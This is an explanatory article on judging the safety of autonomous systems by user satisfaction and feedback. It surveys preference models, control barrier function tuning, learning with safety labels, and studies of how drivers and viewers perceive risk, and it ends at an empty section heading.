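# User Satisfaction as a Test of Safety in Autonomous Systems

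## What does it mean to judge safety by a user's satisfaction?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose their own actions, such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and drones. For many tasks, nobody can write down in advance what counts as safe. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, give the example of a robot waiter. To rule out spills, an engineer would have to model the robot's speed, the weight on the tray and everything the robot might touch. Some diners are also comfortable with the robot a foot or two away, while others want it farther back. So designers sometimes let a person watch the system and react to it instead of writing a rule. The general term for using people's reactions to learn what they want is preference elicitation.

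In each feedback round, the system acts, the user responds and the system updates, and then the round repeats. In some designs this loop can end simply because the user has no complaints left. The robot of Xie and colleagues, for example, keeps learning until its updates converge "or the user is satisfied with the robot motion". *PrioriTouch* (2025) describes a similar loop for robot arms that touch people's bodies. When the user reacts to a touch, the robot changes its limit on contact force, backs off to a safe position and works out new priorities in a simulation before it tries again.

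User satisfaction here means the user's statement that the behaviour they observed needs no further change. Often the user says nothing, and the designer chooses to treat that silence as such a statement.

### Kinds of feedback

Users can give feedback in several ways. In a pairwise comparison, they pick the better of two behaviours. In a rating, they score a single behaviour on a scale, such as 1 to 5. In a directional correction, they say which way the system should move but not how far, for example "left" when a car is drifting right. They give a stop label by halting a run when it looks unsafe.

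These carry different amounts of information. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes comparisons and corrections as relative, because both judge a behaviour against another one rather than on an absolute scale. Stop labels are absolute, but there are very few of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats emergency stops as too sparse to teach a system its whole goal, and fit only to supplement something else. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) rely on stops alone, but only to learn where a drone gets into trouble, and they count every run the user lets finish as safe.

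In the experiments for *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the researchers told participants to take over when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal, or just different from what they wanted. A takeover therefore doesn't show which of these reasons the participant had.

People are inconsistent too, so designers need a model of noisy answers. For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each behaviour a score r and sets

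P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) calls β the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the higher score almost every time. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the user prefers A about 73% of the time with β = 1 and about 95% of the time with β = 3. Ghosal and colleagues found that guessing β too high does more harm than guessing it too low, because the robot then becomes overconfident and fits its scores to the user's mistakes.

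If both scores rise by ten, the probability is still 73%, because, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes, only the difference between scores enters the formula. So no number of comparisons between A and B can show whether both are excellent or both end in a crash.

### Three jobs for one silence

Suppose the user has stopped complaining. A designer might want that fact to do any of three jobs, and the jobs need different evidence.

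One use of user satisfaction is to set a trade-off, such as how much longer a trip may take so that the robot keeps farther from the furniture. As long as all the options are safe enough, the user is the authority on this trade-off, and comparisons are the right tool. The designer needs to offer choices in which the faster route passes closer to the furniture, and the user's answers must be consistent enough to show how much extra time they would accept for more clearance.

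User feedback can also mark where the unsafe region lies, but plain comparisons do this badly. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained a car in a racing game on 500 answers about pairs of short clips. When the user only picked the better clip, there was no obvious effect on how often the car left the road. In another version, the user first answered whether each clip was safe, and chose between them only if both were. That car left the road significantly less often than the cars trained on plain preferences (p = 0.0036 and p = 0.0215 for two variants). It scored somewhat lower, and each query took less than a second longer.

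Most of those labels came from one person, but a second labeller went through the same clips. Excluding pairs that either of them skipped, they disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and about 23% of pairs where both clips were safe. That is roughly what one would expect if leaving the road is a matter of fact and good driving is partly a matter of taste, though two labellers in a simple game are weak evidence.

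Experts also often prefer answers that they don't consider safer. When clinicians compared AI answers for *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), they rated the answer they preferred as no safer than the other in 39 to 46% of votes, depending on the aspect of safety. To mark an unsafe region, a designer therefore needs direct judgements of safety, examples from both sides of the boundary, and a user who can recognise danger. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that assuming users can recognise danger when they can't may be "dangerous or even fatal".

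The remaining use of a user's satisfaction is to declare the system finished. Feldman and colleagues say in a footnote that if a user watches a large number of runs and stops none of them, the original controller is "presumably safe enough" and needs no modification. This is a claim about runs that nobody has watched yet, so even a perfect judge of danger couldn't support it after seeing one uneventful trip. The user has to watch many runs, and their starting conditions have to resemble the ones the system will meet in use, which is why Feldman and colleagues ask for this when they collect their data.

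### The delivery robot

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stated the idea in its strongest form in the title of their paper, *Preference Adaptation: user satisfaction is all you need!* They wrote for engineers of self-adaptive systems, software that revises its own plans as conditions change. They assumed that people struggle to state their priorities as numbers but recognise bad behaviour when they see it.

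Their example is a robot that carries goods across a home, modelled as a 10 × 10 grid. The user cares about safety, efficiency and privacy. Each path segment has a safety cost of 1 if obstacles occlude it, 0.5 if they partly occlude it and 0.1 if it is clear. The efficiency cost is the number of segments. Entering a private spot adds a privacy cost of 1, and entering a semi-private one adds 0.5. The utility for each quality is 10 minus its cost, and the robot takes the path with the highest weighted sum of the three utilities.

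The user never sets the weights directly. When they reject a place on the robot's path, the program searches for new weights that would have avoided it. It tries 171 candidates (all the ways to split 1 into three positive multiples of 0.05), computes the robot's best path under each, and discards any candidate whose path still crosses the rejected place. From the rest, it picks the one closest to the old weights by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. This choice is based on the assumption that people change their priorities in small steps, for which the paper cites data on taxi drivers.

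No people took part. The researchers simulated the user with a "true" set of weights and generated a complaint at the first point where the robot's path departed from the one those weights would produce. In their worked example, the robot started with weights of 0.05 for safety, 0.05 for efficiency and 0.90 for privacy, while the simulated user's were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The first update raised the similarity between the two sets of weights only from 0.23 to 0.28. The complaints stopped after the third update, when the robot's weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

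The estimated weights still differ from the user's. Their similarity is 0.93, and privacy counts for three times what it should. But both sets of weights pick the same path for this errand, so the simulated user had no further objections. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a new destination or a moved obstacle could lead to new complaints and a better estimate. The user's silence therefore showed that the robot behaved correctly on this trip, but not how it would behave on the next.

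Improvement was also not entirely steady before the simulated user fell silent. With one set of true weights, the first update lowered the user's utility for 14 of the 171 possible starting points. By the third update, utility was no lower than before for any starting point.

This is a reasonable, if preliminary, result about trade-offs, but it shows almost nothing about safety, because the researchers measured only the similarity of the weights, the number of updates, and utility according to the user. They treated the user's preference as the ground truth, so the robot could not score badly by satisfying a user with poor judgement. They did not count collisions. Their robot always ends up exactly where its plan sends it, and an obstacle is a segment with a higher penalty. They left hard constraints, and conflicts between those constraints and users' complaints, to future work.

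### Twenty people and no safety

In the follow-up, *User-Driven Adaptation* (2024), 20 real users watched simulated drives on three maps, each with four possible routes. The system began with equal weights and recommended a route. Participants could then complain that the route was too noisy, too bumpy or too long, or that they just disliked the road. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate weights instead of checking them all, updated the weights before the next map.

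| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Participants who ranked the recommended route first, of 20 | 4 | 12 | 19 |

Participants also rated each route from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). The median rating for the recommended route, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.5 on the first map to 0.75 on the other two. All 20 participants agreed, 12 of them strongly, that the recommendations increasingly satisfied them. The median similarity between the system's weights and the ones participants reported afterwards rose from 0.926 to 0.990, though equal weights had been a good initial guess.

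Everybody got the adapted routes, so some of the improvement could have come from the maps or from growing familiarity. Still, complaints fell from 20 to 2, a large enough drop to reasonably conclude that complaints can steer a system towards what people like.

But participants' preferences often changed during the experiment. Only 7 of the 20 reported the same priorities before and after. One disliked long routes at first but changed their mind after watching the noisy, bumpy short ones.

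The three attributes were efficiency, scenery and road condition, and did not include safety. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that safety is one of many things that matter in autonomous driving, and explain that they picked attributes which participants could perceive directly and which were easy to simulate and measure. That was sensible for a short study, but it means that the only one of the two studies with human users can't show whether their satisfaction tracks safety.

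### A cost is not a constraint

The robot's arithmetic has a deeper problem, which better users would not fix. This hypothetical example uses the 2023 study's cost scheme. Path A has six segments: one occluded, one partly occluded and four clear. Path B goes around the obstacles in nine clear segments. Neither path enters a private area. The weights on safety, efficiency and privacy are s, e and p.

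| | Safety cost | Length | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1.9 | 6 | 8.1s + 4e + 10p |
| Path B | 0.9 | 9 | 9.1s + 1e + 10p |

B's total is higher than A's by s − 3e, so the robot takes the clear route, B, only when the safety weight is more than three times the efficiency weight. With weights of 0.3 for safety, 0.3 for efficiency and 0.4 for privacy, it takes A, through the obstacles. The user objects to the occluded segment. Under the study's rule, the nearest weights that avoid it are 0.4 for safety, 0.1 for efficiency and 0.5 for privacy, so the privacy weight rises even though nobody mentioned privacy. The robot now takes B, and the user is content.

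Then someone shuts a door, and the clear route grows to 14 segments. Its safety cost is now 1.4, still lower than A's, but the extra length outweighs that advantage, so the clear route scores 8.04 and A scores 8.64. The robot therefore goes back through the occluded segment, using the same weights that had satisfied the user. The complaint had only changed how much extra length the robot would accept to avoid the obstacle, and the detour now exceeds that amount.

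The sum also doesn't set an acceptable risk of collision. An occluded segment counts as 1 whether the robot hits something there one time in ten or one time in a million. The user's complaints can push the weights past the point where B is chosen, but no setting of the weights represents a limit such as "at most one collision in ten thousand trips".

A safety constraint works differently. It is a condition the behaviour must always meet, whatever the gain from breaking it. With a constraint against occluded segments, the robot in the example would take the 14-segment route, and if that closed as well it would stay put. In the learning literature the constraint is often a softer one. The system maximises its expected reward subject to

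expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a fixed threshold. Since this limits an average, a single run may still go over. But the system can't buy its way past d by being faster.

Comparisons alone cannot determine the cost limit d. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that two sets of costs can have the same ranking but fall on opposite sides of the limit. Suppose one system's three runs have costs of 1, 2 and 3, and another's have costs of 1, 2 and 30. A user would rank the runs in the same order for both systems, but the average costs are 2 and 11, so with d = 5 the first system passes and the second fails. Real safety costs have a long tail, because one collision often leads to more. Bradley–Terry models tend to learn a symmetric distribution, so they underestimate the average cost and can make an unsafe system appear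 safe.

The remedy is to ask people whether behaviour meets a threshold. Li, Ruan and Geng treat a "safe" or "unsafe" label as a comparison between the run and an imaginary run exactly at the limit. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, do something similar for language models by letting people reject all the answers on offer, which gives the scores a zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, collect comparisons of how well a robot does its task separately from safe-or-unsafe labels for each stretch of behaviour.

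## How does a system turn feedback into a safety limit?

Some part of the robot has to convert an "unsafe" label into a change in what the motors do. Designers have put this step in different places, and the choice affects how much harm a wrong label can do. Some use the labels to adjust a safety filter that engineers have already written. Others want to learn the filter itself from labelled examples, or build the labels into the score that a planner maximises. There are also systems that start from directional corrections or stop labels.

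### Tuning a control barrier function

In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) worked with a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles to reach a goal. They started with the control barrier function, a standard tool of control engineering. To use one, an engineer writes a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For the walking robot, h was the distance to an obstacle, minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle, minus a correction for the robot's heading.

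This h counts as a control barrier function if, in every state, the robot has some command available that satisfies

rate of change of h > −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Cosner and colleagues simply multiplied h by a constant, also called α. So h may shrink, but it has to shrink more and more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it can't shrink at all. A robot that starts out safe and always obeys the condition stays safe, as long as it moves as commanded and knows where the obstacles are.

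Suppose the robot is walking straight at a wall and h is the remaining distance. The condition then limits its speed to α × h. The robot in the study had a top speed of 0.3 metres per second, so it would begin to slow 60 cm from the wall with α = 0.5, but only 6 cm away with α = 5. It never hits the wall in either case, but a person standing in front of the wall would probably prefer one value of α to the other.

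A safety filter enforces the condition by replacing each command from the robot's ordinary controller with the nearest command that satisfies the inequality.

Real robots don't move exactly as commanded, and their cameras misplace obstacles. Cosner and colleagues therefore made the condition stricter:

rate of change of h − φg² − a − b|v| ≥ −αh

Here |v| is the size of the command and g measures how strongly commands affect h. The φ term allows for imperfect walking, while a and b allow for errors in the obstacles' measured positions. The researchers proved that if a and b are large enough, h never falls below −δ²/(4αφ), where δ is the largest gap between the commanded and the actual motion. The robot may therefore cross the boundary, but only to a known depth.

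When Cosner and colleagues used worst-case estimates of how large a and b had to be, the robot was safe but didn't get anywhere. Engineers usually deal with this by loosening the settings by hand until the robot behaves well. Cosner and colleagues instead gave this job to an algorithm, Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, and a user.

### From labels to settings

Each candidate is one combination of α, φ, a and b. The search grid has 10 values for α and 11 for each of the others, for a total of 13,310 combinations. In each feedback round, the robot tries three combinations. The user compares the runs' performance and also gives an ordinal label (one from an ordered set of categories, here only "unsafe" and "safe").

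The algorithm assumes that every combination has a hidden score r for this user, and it models the scores with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over whole functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Feedback on one combination therefore also shifts the estimates for its neighbours, and each estimate comes with a standard deviation that is larger where the user has seen less. Comparisons enter through the Bradley–Terry formula. Labels enter through a similar one:

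P(user labels the run unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − r)/c))

The threshold t separates safe scores from unsafe ones, and c sets how noisy the labels are. The researchers fixed both in advance, setting t to 0.

To choose the next runs, the algorithm uses Thompson sampling: it draws a plausible score function at random from the Gaussian process and picks the combination that scores highest on it. It only considers combinations whose estimated score is at least half a standard deviation above the threshold, so a combination with little user feedback needs a higher estimate. To limit computation, it searches only combinations it has already tried and those near a random line through the current best combination.

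In 50 runs on artificial score functions, the safety restriction reduced the number of unsafe trials and barely slowed the search, but it doesn't rule unsafe trials out. Cosner and colleagues accepted this because even a loosened filter in their set-up steers the robot away from obstacles, so they took an "unsafe" label to mean undesirable behaviour rather than catastrophe.

The trials went as follows. The last column applies the researchers' formula with δ = 1, the value they used in their own plot.

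| Stage | Rounds | Runs | Preferred α, φ, a, b | Lowest h the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30 | 90 | 3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.015 | −0.14 |
| Laboratory | 7 | 21 | 4, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | −0.10 |
| Outdoors on grass | 3 | 9 | 5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.02 | −0.50 |

A user who labelled every run and compared every pair within a round would give 120 labels and 120 comparisons in total. In simulation, the researchers shifted the measured obstacle positions by 10 cm to imitate camera error. The robot learned to pass between the obstacles, with only minor violations of the boundary along the way, while the worst-case settings left it stuck. Each of the two hardware stages continued "until the user was satisfied". The researchers then tried the final settings on other obstacle layouts and published a video of the results.

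This worked, but the theorem no longer covers the resulting robot. The worst-case estimate for b was 0.485, about ten times the largest value on the search grid, 0.05, so every combination the user could have approved was outside the proof's conditions. Even if the formula did apply, the settings that satisfied the user outdoors would permit an intrusion about five times as deep as the laboratory settings would. Cosner and colleagues are open about relaxing the proof's requirements, and a robot that can't reach its goal is useless. But the evidence that the final settings are safe comes from the trials rather than the proof.

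The algorithm also uses a single score for performance and safety, which assumes that the user ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. This assumption fails for a user who calls a stuck robot safe but still prefers a fast one that occasionally brushes a cardboard box.

Researchers are still developing the approach. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a way to tune a barrier function from a person's corrections. An operator steers a flying robot with a controller that pushes back on their hand near obstacles. Afterwards, the operator watches a replay and corrects the push at a few moments, for example by making it stronger near pedestrians. A Gaussian process estimates the desired force between those moments, and the program then searches for barrier settings that would have produced it. Different kinds of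 obstacles can have different settings.

In simulation and hardware experiments, this brought the forces closer to what the operator had asked for. However, the barrier function only determines the push on the operator's hand, which is a warning that the user has personalised. The robot always follows the operator's own command, so the usual guarantee of a barrier function doesn't apply to its motion.

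### A filter that the user can relabel

In both projects an engineer wrote h, and the user only influenced how the robot behaved near an existing boundary. That makes sense for obstacles, because they have edges, but less sense when a robot tosses objects to a person, because only that person can say which throws are too fast or too close for comfort.

*User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022) uses this example to propose that robots learn the boundary itself. The user demonstrates or watches some throws and labels them safe, risky or unsafe. The program then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals or values that would explain a behaviour, to produce a safety value function. This function rates situations by how safe the user would consider them. A filter based on it can be added to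 any controller, including one that has no information about the user.

The most distinctive part of Prabhakar and Billard's proposal is that people could later change the labels on the old demonstrations instead of recording new ones. This is useful because people often get more comfortable with a robot over time.

Suppose the robot has recorded throws at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, and the user labels the two slower ones safe and the two faster ones unsafe. The filter must set its limit between 2 and 3 m/s. If the user later relabels the 3 m/s throw as safe, the limit moves to between 3 and 4 m/s without any new throws. This example also shows why Prabhakar and Billard want the program to ask about examples near the boundary, since asking again about the 1 m/s throw would probably add no information.

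They argue that designers should care more about the user's time than about the number of examples. A robot could, for instance, replay demonstrations that other users had recorded and ask the user only to label them. It would need just as many labels, but the user would spend less time on each.

The proposal includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how many labels a usable filter needs or how often the filter would be wrong. Relabelling is also a concern. A user may become more tolerant without any improvement in the robot's aim, either because they have learned to catch or merely because nothing has gone wrong yet, and the new label is the same in both cases.

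Prabhakar and Billard offer a partial answer by suggesting that the personal filter could work alongside a standard one. If a throw has to pass both, relabelling can remove restrictions that the user added, but not those in the standard filter, which might include force limits or, for a car, fixed traffic rules. They present this arrangement as optional, but it seems closer to necessary for any robot that can injure someone.

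*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) does part of this without user feedback, by learning barrier functions from examples of safe behaviour. It tests them on a simple moving robot, a simplified car, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor. The "expert" in these tests was a program that already had the correct barrier function. A person labelling throws by eye would be much less reliable.

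Personal limits suit physical contact because the same pressure can be fine for one person and painful for another. *Robot Behavior Adaptation in Physical Human-Robot Interactions Based on Learned Safety Preferences* (Majd and Soltani-Zarrin, 2025) addresses this setting. Related work by Ngo and Soltani Zarrin (2025) uses information about the person, the robot and the context to estimate how the person perceives the robot's touch, then recommends behaviour that should improve that perception. They tested a reduced version of the estimator on data from a user study. Their framework uses a learned penalty to reduce discomfort without setting a hard limit on it. *PrioriTouch* also aims to minimise discomfort.

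### Asking about safety before preference

Kazantzidis and colleagues put the safety question into the query itself. The previous section gave their main result, that asking about safety made a simulated racing car leave the road less often. Their method has four steps:

1. A program learns a simulator from recordings of earlier drives, 600 of them for the basic racing game. The recordings include some mistakes, because otherwise the simulator couldn't reproduce one.
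2. The user drives in the learned simulator for about five minutes and deliberately does some things wrong.
3. The program cuts these drives into short clips and asks about them in pairs, with the safety questions first and the preference question only if both clips are safe. The researchers call the safety answers justifications, because they give the reason for rejecting a clip.
4. The program fits a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, to the answers. The car then plans by imagining 15 possible sequences of actions, adding up the predicted scores, and following the best sequence for four steps before it plans again.

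In step 3, each answer becomes a target probability for the Bradley–Terry model. If only one clip is safe, that clip should win with probability 1. If both are safe and the user prefers one, the preferred clip should win with probability 0.75. A target of 0.75 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1, and once the model reaches that gap, the answer no longer changes the scores. No finite gap satisfies a target of 1, so training keeps driving the scores of safe and unsafe clips apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues make the related argument that when the model gives two clips equal scores, a safety answer shifts those scores twice as strongly as an ordinary preference does.

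The researchers compared this method with several others, over ten test drives each. A conventional learning program with access to the game's true score reached the highest return, around 2,800, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The other methods trained entirely in the learned simulator, so they did no real damage. The version with safety questions beat one of these, which asked users to mark single moments as good, neutral or unsafe, on return (p = 0.0002) and time on the grass (p = 0.0149). When the researchers retrained the reward model on the second labeller's answers, the car averaged a return of 2,086 and never touched the grass.

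The method depends heavily on correct answers about pairs that include an unsafe clip. When the researchers corrupted these answers, the model still worked to some extent with up to about 10% wrong, but it failed beyond 15%. The car still mostly stayed on the road when they corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs where both clips were safe.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The number of queries rose from 500 to 1,000 with potholes alone and to 1,500 with both. In this version, the user names the worst thing that happens in either clip and then picks a clip, and each kind of accident has its own target. With only potholes, when the target was 1 for leaving the road and 0.95 for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the targets had the opposite effect. This small difference matters because a target of 0.95 corresponds to a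 score gap of about 2.9, while a target of 1 corresponds to an infinite gap.

In the version with cars, a lower target for crashes led to more crashes, as expected. The collisions also pushed the car into more potholes, which was harder to foresee.

The safety limit that Kazantzidis and colleagues built is still a cost, though a heavily weighted one. The planner has no threshold, so if all 15 imagined sequences are unsafe, it follows the one with the highest score. Sometimes the result looks like a constraint. When the researchers narrowed the road, the car tried above all else to stay on it, and on very sharp turns it usually did so even if it had to stop. But with a higher target for potholes than for grass, the car kept well clear of the potholes by driving on the grass, a trade that a constraint would forbid.

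Gong and colleagues do impose a constraint. They look for the behaviour rule that best fits the user's preferences about the task, on the condition that it assigns the correct safety label to a stretch of behaviour with an average probability of at least δ. This δ is unrelated to the one for the walking robot. A behaviour rule meets the condition by making safe stretches likely and unsafe ones unlikely. In a simulated task where a drone flies in circles, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the normalised cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where anything below 1 counts as safe, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

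That trade-off is impressive, but δ limits disagreement with the labels and doesn't measure collisions. The limit worked in the drone task because the researchers had computed the labels from the true costs.

The method was also tested with human labels in a driving simulator. People who didn't know which method they were watching judged 85% of its runs safe, compared with 77% for a method trained on a single overall preference. Each method had 30 runs on each of two tasks, so the difference is about five runs in 60, which is weak evidence that separate safety questions help. Even with those questions, about one run in seven looked unsafe.

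### What each design takes for granted

| Design | What the user provides | What the designer must supply | What the feedback changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosner and colleagues | Comparisons and safety labels for whole runs | The barrier function, a model of the robot's motion and a way to locate obstacles | Four settings of the safety filter |
| Prabhakar and Billard | Labelled demonstrations, with new labels later | A learning method and, ideally, a baseline filter | The boundary itself |
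| Kazantzidis and colleagues | A safety answer for each clip, then a preference if both are safe | Recordings that include mistakes, and a target for each kind of accident | The score that the planner maximises |
| Gong and colleagues | Task preferences and safety labels for stretches of behaviour | Recorded behaviour and the required agreement δ | The rule that chooses actions |

A user's mistakes do less damage when the designer supplies more of the safety limit. If the walking robot's user wrongly calls a run safe, the filter may become too loose, but it still measures the distance to real obstacles and slows the robot down as that distance shrinks. If the same person wrongly labels a throw, the learned boundary itself moves, and without a baseline filter nothing else prevents an unsafe throw. However, a hand-written h covers only the dangers the designer thought of. If the designer didn't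 consider that the robot might frighten a dog, for example, no setting of α, φ, a and b will account for it.

In all four designs, people are asked whether something *is* safe, but not how often it may go wrong. A user who labels a run "safe" may mean that nothing bad happened, or that nothing bad was likely to happen. A near miss is safe in the first sense but not the second. The two labellers of the racing game disagreed over cases like this, such as when a car veered slightly towards the grass and quickly corrected itself.

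### When both options are unsafe

Suppose a delivery robot makes two trips down a corridor. It brushes against a child on trip A and knocks the child over on trip B. Asked which trip was better, the user picks A, but this doesn't mean they approve of either trip. A program that records only "A is better than B" stores the same record it would store if both trips had been flawless and A had been slightly quicker.

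The formulas from the walking robot show how much a safety label adds. Take the threshold as 0 and the noise as 1, and compare two hypotheses about the user's scores:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A | Chance of labelling A unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trips are fine | 2 | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| Both trips are unsafe | −1 | −2 | 73% | 73% |

The preference fits both hypotheses equally well, but a single "unsafe" label for A favours the second by about six to one. If the user labels B unsafe as well, the odds rise to about twenty to one.

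In the racing-game method, when the user calls both corridor clips unsafe, the program skips the preference question and sets the target to 0.5. This is an improvement, because trip A gets no credit for beating B. But two safe clips that the user likes equally also get a target of 0.5, so this pair trains the reward model only to give A and B similar scores, not to give both low scores. That training comes from other pairs, in which one clip is safe and the other isn't. The method also discards the difference between brushing against a child and knocking one over, which would matter a great deal to a planner with no safe choices left.

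The version with potholes and cars keeps that difference but brings back some of the original problem. If one clip shows a car on the grass and the other shows a crash, the user names the crash and picks the first clip. The target is then the same as if the car in that clip had been driving perfectly.

A designer who has already collected preferences may be able to correct them afterwards. *Preferred, Not Safer* did this using clinicians' separate scores for harmlessness and accuracy. It reversed a clinician's preference whenever the clinician had scored the other answer higher on either measure, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. The new ranking takes safety into account, but it only compares answers with each other, so when two answers are both harmful, it still places the less harmful one higher.

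Comparisons can rank safe runs above unsafe ones under some conditions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers a crowd of users who have different goals but all object to the same unsafe actions. If every user would prefer any safe run to any unsafe one, then a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from the whole crowd also scores every safe run above every unsafe one. Designers with many users could get this ranking without safety labels, but they would still need some labels to find where in the ranking the safe runs end. The condition also fails if some users would accept a little danger to get what they want.

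Adding labels to comparisons doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the two can conflict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a toy example with answers from a language model, where a cost above zero means "unsafe". One answer is very safe, with a cost of −0.9. Another is also labeled "safe", but people consistently judge it slightly more harmful than the first. Each of those comparisons pushes the second answer's cost up, and each label pushes it down. Five answers form ten possible pairs, which gives two comparisons for every label. The best-fitting cost of the second answer is then about +0.1, so the model classes it as unsafe despite its "safe" label.

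With one comparison per label, the same calculation gives −0.45, and the answer stays on the safe side. So the position of the line depends partly on how many questions of each kind the designer happened to ask. In this example, the error unintentionally makes the system too cautious, which is better than not cautious enough.

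## When people say a machine behaves safely, are they right?

All the designs in the previous section assume that users can usually tell safe behaviour from unsafe. But users can mistakenly accept dangerous behaviour or reject safe behaviour. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) describes both mistakes in drivers who supervise a car that steers and brakes by itself. Drivers who overestimate the risk take over unnecessarily, and those who underestimate it fail to take over when they should.

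A needless complaint makes a robot slower or more cautious than it has to be, while a mistaken approval leaves dangerous behavior in place and may also end the feedback that could have corrected it. An overall rate of agreement counts both errors equally. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 trips and ten of them are dangerous. A viewer who calls every trip safe is right 99% of the time but misses all ten dangerous trips. A viewer who flags all ten, along with 40 harmless trips, is right only 96% of the time but is much better at recognizing danger.

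To count how often people misjudge a machine's safety, researchers have to compare perceived safety (how safe a person judges or feels the machine's behaviour to be) with measured safety. Most studies have too few collisions to measure safety by counting them, so researchers often use surrogate measures, physical quantities that indicate the risk of a crash. One is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed of approach.

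### Gaps that drivers accept

How people drive reveals some of what they consider safe. In *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, del Re and Olaverri-Monreal (2022) used drone recordings of German motorways to find 1,546 lane changes that followed an overtake, with no other traffic close by. In some, the faster car moved back in front of the car it had passed, and in the others, the slower car pulled out behind the car that had just passed it. The researchers assumed that drivers change lanes only when it seems safe, so they treated the gap at that moment as one the driver had judged safe, without asking the driver.

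They then assessed the gaps with two surrogate measures. Time headway is the gap divided by the following car's speed, and values below about one second usually count as risky. The other measure, PICUD, imagines that the front car brakes suddenly and the following car does the same after a short delay. It gives the distance between them once both have stopped:

PICUD = (v_lead² − v_follow²) / 2a + gap − v_follow × t

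Here a is the braking rate, 3.3 m/s², and t is the following driver's reaction time, one second. A result of zero or less counts as dangerous.

| Average at the start of the lane change | Slower car pulls out behind | Faster car moves in front |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 832 | 714 |
| Gap | 10.7 m | 17.3 m |
| Time headway | 0.375 s | 0.616 s |
| PICUD | 30.8 m | 50.3 m |

Drivers accepted much smaller gaps to a car ahead than to a car behind. The largest difference between the two groups in the share of drivers below a given headway was 37.5 percentage points. Convex side mirrors distort distance, but del Re and Olaverri-Monreal note that this effect is too small to explain the whole difference.

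Whether people are wrong about safety depends on which danger is meant, and for these drivers two measures give different answers. Both average headways are well under one second, which suggests that the drivers misjudged the danger. But PICUD shows more than 30 metres to spare, which suggests that they didn't. The measures disagree because the car in front was about 5 m/s faster, so the gap was growing, and headway doesn't account for that. At the average speeds, a driver who pulled out with a 10.7-metre gap would have a full second of headway about 3.6 seconds later without braking. But PICUD assumes that the front car brakes at a moderate rate. If it hit something and stopped dead, the driver behind would have less than four-tenths of a second to react.

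### Ratings of drives that passed or failed

For *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) showed simulated self-driving tests to 50 people, 37 of them from computer science, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. The participants rated each drive from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). Separately, software marked each drive as a pass if the car stayed in its lane and a fail if it didn't.

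Participants tended to rate the failed drives lower than the passed drives, but the ratings overlapped a lot. The effect size (A12) was 0.34, meaning that a random rating of a failed drive would be higher than a random rating of a passed drive about 34% of the time, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. The p-value was tiny (6 × 10⁻¹⁴), but the test treated hundreds of ratings from the same 50 people as independent, so the effect size is a better guide.

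Participants who disagreed with the software weren't necessarily wrong. The software checked only lane-keeping, so it would pass a car that ran a red light, an example the researchers give. A viewer who objected to that drive would appear to be rejecting safe behaviour, even though they were right that it was unsafe.

Participants also considered what the car might hit. Among the failed drives, they rated those without obstacles higher than those with obstacles (A12 = 0.71), even though the software gave all of them the same mark. Among the passed drives, obstacles made no clear difference (A12 = 0.56, p = 0.06). One participant rated a drive as safe although the car ended up off the road, because "there was no object it bumped into". The participant described this drive fairly, but the lack of a collision is a poor reason to approve a car that will leave other roads too.

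### Why safe behaviour can seem dangerous

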